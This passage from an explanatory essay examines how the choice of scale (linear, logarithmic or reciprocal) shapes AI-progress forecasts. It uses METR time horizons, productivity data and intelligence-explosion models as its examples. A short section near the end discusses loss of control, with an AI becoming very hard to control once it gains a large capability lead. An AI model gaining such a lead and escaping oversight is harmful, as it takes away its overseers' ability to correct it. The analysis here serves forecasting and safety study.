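Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of an equally demanding two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the single long run is more likely to succeed, because failure is less likely in its second hour than in its first. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, that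 result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

The test assumes that difficulty doesn't vary systematically with task length. Interpreting the result as a change during the task also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't confirm either assumption, because nobody ran the same task at several lengths. Zhao's result weakens Ord's second position more than it supports the first.

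Errors in the human times could also account for much of Opus 4.5's low ratio. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for them might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. For Opus 4.5, that would give horizons of 202 and 32 minutes, a ratio of 0.16. METR couldn't rule out a 60% reduction and a 50% increase, which would give a ratio of 0.35, slightly above the constant-rate model's prediction. The low ratio may therefore be weaker evidence against that model than it appears.

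### When a test runs out of hard tasks

To estimate a 50% horizon, researchers need tasks that the model often fails. METR's suite began to run short of them in 2026. In January, METR (2026) introduced a version with 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous one. Even so, METR later added its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

When a model's estimated horizon is longer than any task in the suite, the estimate depends on the assumed curve. Suppose a model completes 80% of 16-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. If its 80% horizon is 0.32 of its 50% horizon, as Ord's constant rate predicts, the 50% horizon is 50 hours. If the ratio is about 0.09, as for Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is 171 hours. The suite has no tasks long enough to test directly which is right.

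A perfect score is even less informative. If a model completes all 31 long tasks, its estimated log-odds of success are infinite, but a model with a true failure rate of 9% would complete them all about one time in 20. Running the same tasks again helps only a little, because a model that succeeds at a task once usually succeeds again.

Thin coverage can also affect the middle of a scale. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. One more success in that range raised the success rate there by seven percentage points. The task topics were public, so a developer could have trained for them, even by accident. A commenter replied that six years of earlier models and similar trends in other data sets also support the exponential trend. This evidence is a good defence of the trend,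 but it doesn't make the latest measurement more precise.

On ordinary benchmarks, faulty questions can hide progress before scores reach 100%. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 1% scores about 97.0%, and one with a true error rate of 0.1% scores about 97.9%. The errors in the key shrink the gap between the two models from 2.3 to less than 0.4 in log-odds. Converting scores to log-odds magnifies differences near the top of the scale, including those caused by bad questions and small samples.

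### The last step on two axes

A logarithmic axis of time horizons shrinks the uncertainty about the latest models as much as it shrinks their gains. METR (2026) puts the usual margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. The table shows this for two charts one metre high, a linear one from zero to 16 hours and a logarithmic one from one minute to 16 hours. The horizons are 4 minutes for GPT-4, 293 for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6.

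| | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | 30 cm | 63 cm |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 44 cm | 13 cm |
| Margin of error for GPT-4 | 0.6 cm | 20 cm |
| Margin of error for Opus 4.6 | 112 cm | 20 cm |

On the logarithmic chart, the two margins of error are equally long, although GPT-4's runs from 2 to 8 minutes and Opus 4.6's from 6 to 24 hours. On the linear chart, GPT-4's margin is too small to notice, and Opus 4.6's doesn't fit on the page.

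A manager deciding whether to give an agent a full day's work needs to know about those 18 hours of uncertainty, which only the linear chart makes obvious. Small differences between leading models aren't meaningful on either chart. A 10% longer horizon sits 1.4 centimetres higher on the logarithmic axis, and according to METR's note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

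## How does the choice of scale change a forecast?

Suppose a measure of AI progress reads 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years. It will reach 640 in 30 years if it keeps adding 20 a year, as it did last year, but in four years if it keeps doubling.

Both forecasts extend a straight line through the last two readings, one on a linear scale and the other on a logarithmic scale, and using another scale would change the forecast date again.

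| Scale on which the line is straight | Years from 40 to 640 | What the line implies for the first reading |
|---|---|---|
| The reading itself | 30 | 0 |
| Its square root | 10 | 6.9 |
| Its logarithm | 4 | 10 |
| Its reciprocal | 0.9 | 13.3 |

The reciprocal is an ordinary choice of scale, and people switch to it whenever they replace tasks per hour with hours per task. On that scale the line reaches zero after one year, which would make the original measure infinite.

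Changing the scale doesn't alter a forecast if the forecaster converts the model along with the data. The rule "the measure doubles every year" is y = 10·2ᵗ, where t counts years from the first reading. In base-2 logarithms it becomes log₂ y = log₂ 10 + t, and both versions give y = 640 when t is 6. The dates in the table differ because each row extends a straight line on a different scale. A line that is straight on one scale is curved on the others, so each row represents a different hypothesis about how the measure grows.

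Data can sometimes distinguish between these hypotheses. The actual first reading was 10, which fits only the logarithmic line. But if each reading could be off by a third either way, the data couldn't rule out any of the four lines. For example, the true values could be 9, 22 and 35, which would fit steady addition.

### A long test on productivity

Economists disagree in the same way about total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that its amounts of labour and capital don't explain. The usual formula is

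Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and α is about 0.3. Textbook models assume that A grows by a constant percentage each year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it grows by a constant amount.

Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983, George and Daniela, who have data on American productivity since 1947. George fits a straight line to the logarithm of productivity, and Daniela fits one to productivity itself. Up to 1983, the two lines fit about equally well. From 1984 to 2019, Daniela's forecast stays close to the actual figures, while George's is much too high. With productivity in 1947 set to 1, it rose by about 0.0245 a year, reaching 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. Growth at a constant percentage that also reached 1.88 in 1983 would have reached 3.54 in 2019. Economists call the shortfall a productivity slowdown. Philippon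 thinks they were using the wrong benchmark, because the yearly additions never shrank.

The result from one split of the data could be due to chance, so Philippon repeated the test over a longer period. For each year, he estimated the trend using only earlier data and forecast 10 or 20 years ahead. The errors below are fractions of average productivity.

| Typical error, United States, 1890–2019 | Constant amount | Constant percentage |
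|---|---|---|
| 10 years ahead | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| 20 years ahead | 0.145 | 0.209 |

The constant amount also gave better ten-year forecasts in all 23 countries he studied. He warns that a good fit to past data is deceptive, and that it takes at least ten years of new data to tell the two rules apart at realistic growth rates.

An essay in reply, *Report likelihood ratios*, calculates that American data since 1954 are about 50 times as probable under the linear model as under the exponential one. But the exponential model assumes that yearly shocks stay the same size in percentage terms, and they have shrunk since 1954. When the shocks were allowed to shrink over time in both models, the ratio fell to 1.56. Someone who began with even odds would then give the linear model a probability of only 61%.

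Philippon counts the same fact in favour of his model. After the Second World War, the standard deviation of growth rates fell from 4.9% to 1.5%, but that of yearly changes in absolute terms fell only from 0.13 to 0.11. Shocks of constant absolute size would explain both figures, because they shrink relative to a growing total. If the economy became calmer for some other reason, it is a coincidence that the absolute changes stayed about as volatile as before. Choosing a scale for a forecast therefore also means assuming that the noise is constant on that scale, and much of the statistical evidence for a scale can come from the noise.

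For a long forecast the path matters more than the noise around it, so errors in the forecasts themselves are the better evidence. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report ten-year errors for the United States of 0.26 with constant amounts and 0.40 with constant percentages, on an index that starts at 1 in 1890. They also let the size of the shocks change up to three times in both models, and the data still favoured constant amounts. That answers much of the objection. Their table of errors favours constant amounts in 22 of 23 countries. (It shows Greece as the exception, although they name Ireland.)

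Jones and colleagues don't claim to have found the true law, and they admit that they couldn't reject a curve that bends upwards less than an exponential does. The summary of a National Bureau of Economic Research version calls American growth "conditionally additive". Neither the linear nor the exponential rule predicted the break around 1930, when the yearly additions grew to about three times their earlier size, so earlier forecasts were too low on both scales. The case for a straight line is weaker over much longer periods. *Report likelihood ratios* compares the two models on British data from the 1200s onwards, with the same number of breaks in each, and finds a ratio of 3,742 in favour of the exponential, though it considers a mistake in the calculation more likely than so extreme a result.

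### Linear in which unit?

The linear result also depends on how economists measure productivity. They can multiply all output by A, or multiply only labour, as if there were more workers. The equivalent multiplier for labour is A^(1/(1−α)), or about A^1.43. If A goes from 1 to 2 to 3 over equal periods, the labour multiplier goes from 1 to 2.7 to 4.8, so they cannot both rise in a straight line.

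Philippon tried several versions on American data since 1947. A rises in a nearly straight line if it includes the gains from better education, and the labour multiplier rises in a nearly straight line if it excludes those gains. He found no clear statistical reason to prefer either description, but they lead to different forecasts for the distant future. If A rises by a constant amount each year, living standards rise by ever larger amounts. If the labour multiplier rises that way, the yearly gain in living standards from productivity levels off.

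Exponential growth doesn't have this problem, because any power of an exponential is another exponential. A forecaster who says that productivity grows by a constant percentage doesn't have to decide which of the two units is right, but one who says it grows by a constant amount does.

A similar test for AI starts from GPT-4 in March 2023 and forecasts the level of Claude Opus 4.6, released 35 months later. Every rule in the table except the last uses roughly the pace before 2024. The last rule generously assumes that each year adds as much as all earlier progress combined.

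| Rule | Forecast for February 2026 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| The ECI gains 8 points a year | 149.5 | 155.0 |
| The 50% time horizon doubles every 7 months | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| The 50% time horizon gains 4 minutes a year | 16 minutes | 12 hours |

Adding minutes fails badly, so the test can reject a scale. The other two rules are also too low, because both trends became steeper in 2024, much as American productivity did around 1930. (The test uses hindsight, since neither measure existed in 2023.)

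### Does logarithmic intelligence rule out an explosion?

Some people doubt that there could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, because they think intelligence rises with the logarithm of compute. Exponential growth in compute would then bring only linear growth in intelligence. The 2026 argument that an order of magnitude of effective compute is equivalent to about 50 IQ points leads to a forecast of this kind, with AI reaching an IQ of perhaps 300 to 500 in the early 2030s unless self-improvement or economic growth greatly speeds up progress.

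The width of that range comes mostly from the number of IQ points assumed per order of magnitude of compute, and has little to do with the logarithm. AI models scored about 125 on IQ tests in the first half of 2026. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, 50 points per order of magnitude gives an IQ of 375 five years later. The argument's range of 25 to 100 points gives 250 to 625, while the 15 to 20 points a year that tests have recorded give 200 to 225. The meaning of such scores is also unclear. If IQ follows a bell curve, only about one person in 10⁴⁰ would score 300, so no population could be large enough to calibrate a test at that level.

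Whether this growth counts as slow depends on the unit. Under the argument's assumptions, gaining 50 IQ points multiplies the odds of solving a typical question by 81, so if an AI gains 50 points every year, its IQ grows linearly but its odds grow exponentially. We would have to say which consequences we care about before calling one of these an explosion and not the other.

A logarithmic scale can't remove a singularity, a date at which a quantity becomes infinite. If compute becomes infinite on a certain day, so does its logarithm, and the same is true of any increasing scale without an upper limit. Defenders of the argument accept this but reply that physics rules out infinite compute.

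The reply is stronger than it looks, because the logarithm of such a curve rises very slowly until the end. Suppose compute is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. Compute is then 10 times its one-year-before level with five weeks left, 100 times with four days left, and about 30 million times with one second left. At 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, the growth over the year up to that last second adds only about 375 points. Any physical limit on compute would stop the growth long before the logarithm became large. By one rough estimate, using all the Sun's power would allow about 25 orders of magnitude more compute than today's AI chips provide, which would add 1,000 to 1,500 points.

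A modest gap on a logarithmic scale can decide a contest. Chess programs are a good example of logarithmic returns because they gain about 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Advantage in compute | Lead in Elo points | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 242 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 98.5% |

Each further advantage takes ten times as much compute and adds less to the score, yet the weaker side has almost no chance in the last row of the table. Conflicts outside chess depend on resources, position and luck as well as skill, so these percentages don't apply to them. But someone can accept logarithmic returns and still worry about losing control of AI. The argument's own premise is that a lead of about 100 IQ points is enough to make an AI very hard to control. At 50 points a year, an AI would gain that lead in two years, or in six months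 if progress were four times as fast.

### The unit that feeds back

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a version of the explosion argument that doesn't rely on a measure of general intelligence. It requires only some capacity for which every increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. If a system that is 10% better can build successors that are also at least 10% better, improvement can continue from one generation to the next.

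This condition doesn't depend on whether we use the capacity or its square, because a 10% increase becomes a 21% increase for both the builder and its successor. But we can't use the capacity's logarithm, because percentage increases in a logarithm depend on the unit we measure the capacity in.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that intelligence would grow as fast as the argument for an intelligence explosion requires. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess. But chess ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, so these gains mean that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by four. Whether such gains are too slow for an explosion depends on how much they would add to AI research.

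Models of self-improvement measure AI software by its effect on research. Eth and Davidson took this approach in 2025. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their conclusion that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI fully automates AI research.

A simplified model shows how this works. Let R be the total research on AI software so far, and let A be the level of the software, defined so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Suppose that

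A = R^r

Each doubling of R then brings r doublings of A. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research accumulates in proportion to A. With a suitable unit of time,

dR/dt = A = R^r

If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The table shows what happens on either side.

| r | Time for each doubling of A | Long-run growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the one before | as the fourth power of time |
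| 1 | the same | exponential |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the one before | infinite at a finite date |

The threshold of 1 applies only if research grows in proportion to A. If software is measured by B = A² instead, then B = R^(2r), and a value of 0.8 becomes 1.6. Research grows with the square root of B, so the threshold for B is 2. Comparing 1.6 with 1 would wrongly predict an explosion, even though only the scale has changed. In general, replacing A with A^p changes r to pr and the threshold from 1 to p.

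The same model shows where the argument from logarithmic intelligence goes wrong. Define intelligence as I = ln A. By the equations above,

dI/dt = r·e^((1 − 1/r)·I)

If intelligence is defined as the logarithm of A, it rises in a straight line only when r is 1. Its growth slows when r is below 1, and it becomes infinite on the same date as A when r is above 1. The definition alone does not determine which of these happens, because each added unit of intelligence multiplies the amount of research the software can do.

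Using the wrong unit for productivity could easily mislead a forecaster. If the amount of research each year had stayed constant, R would have risen in a straight line. Philippon found that A rises in a straight line too, so r would be 1. Using the multiplier for labour instead of A would give r = 1.43 from the same data. Research effort has in fact grown, so both values are too high, but the second would still be 1.43 times the first. Anyone applying the threshold has to decide whether A, the labour multiplier or neither measures the ability to do more research.

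In AI, the definition is clearest for gains in efficiency. A method that lets the same chips run twice as many copies of a model doubles the number of AI researchers. If a new model is smarter instead, we have to decide how many copies of the old model it is worth, which brings back some of the difficulty of measuring capability. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* builds on the earlier analysis and includes an appendix that treats r for efficiency improvements alone.

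They also allow for diminishing returns to parallel labour and for an upper limit on how good software can get. Twice as many researchers working at the same time usually achieve less than twice as much. If research grows only as A^0.7, 0.7·r has to exceed 1 for an explosion, so an r of 1.2 would not be enough. A limit on software would eventually end any explosion, even with a high r.

r is hard to measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed ways to estimate how research input turns into new ideas, including in software, and concluded that the remaining obstacles need further empirical work. Davidson and Houlden say that their estimates and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on a single 2024 source, so the agreement between the two analyses is not independent confirmation.

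### Which curves do forecasters extend?

Forecasters who extend the ECI in a straight line and those who extend METR's time horizon as an exponential mostly make the same forecast. One milestone, which METR and others favour according to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, is a time horizon of one month of human work, or about 167 hours. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short. Those doublings would take about a year if each equals 3.8 ECI points and the ECI rises 14 points a year, or 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Someone who instead extended the time horizon in a straight line, adding 7 hours every three months as happened between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, would expect to wait more than five years.

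The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has also used curves that rise faster than an exponential, with each doubling of the horizon taking less time than the one before. One argument for such a curve is that going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* reports that the group extrapolates the 80% horizon to between 3 and 125 years of human work.

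The next table shows how much the curve's shape matters over such distances. The calculations start from an 80% horizon of 40 minutes and assume that the next doubling takes four months and that a year has 2,000 working hours. The 10% changes are illustrative.

| Each doubling takes | Time until 3-year tasks | Time until 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the one before | 8.3 years | 16 years |
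| The same time | 4.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 10% less than the one before | 2.5 years | 2.9 years |

On the last curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so choosing a target horizon of 125 years instead of 3 barely changes the forecast date. If each doubling takes longer than the one before, the same choice changes the date by nearly eight years.

Distinguishing these curves with new data would take a while. After one year, the horizon would be 6.7, 8 or 10.4 times as long, and these differences are within METR's usual margin of error, a factor of two in each direction. After two years, it would be 30, 64 or 415 times as long. Those values are easy to distinguish in principle, but even the lowest is a horizon of 20 hours, longer than METR could measure reliably with its tasks in early 2026.

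A forecaster can check whether doubling times are getting shorter without deciding which power of the horizon is the right measure. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, each doubling of its square takes about 5% less, so the logarithm of either measure curves upwards when plotted against time.

If the ECI keeps rising in step with the logarithm of the horizon, it should then bend upwards too. On the last curve in the table, it would gain about 13 points in the first year and 20 in the second. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models has stayed nearly straight since September 2024, which is some evidence against a curve this steep over those two years. However, METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025 points the other way. A forecaster could also expect doubling times to start shortening only once AI can handle longer tasks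 or does most of the research.
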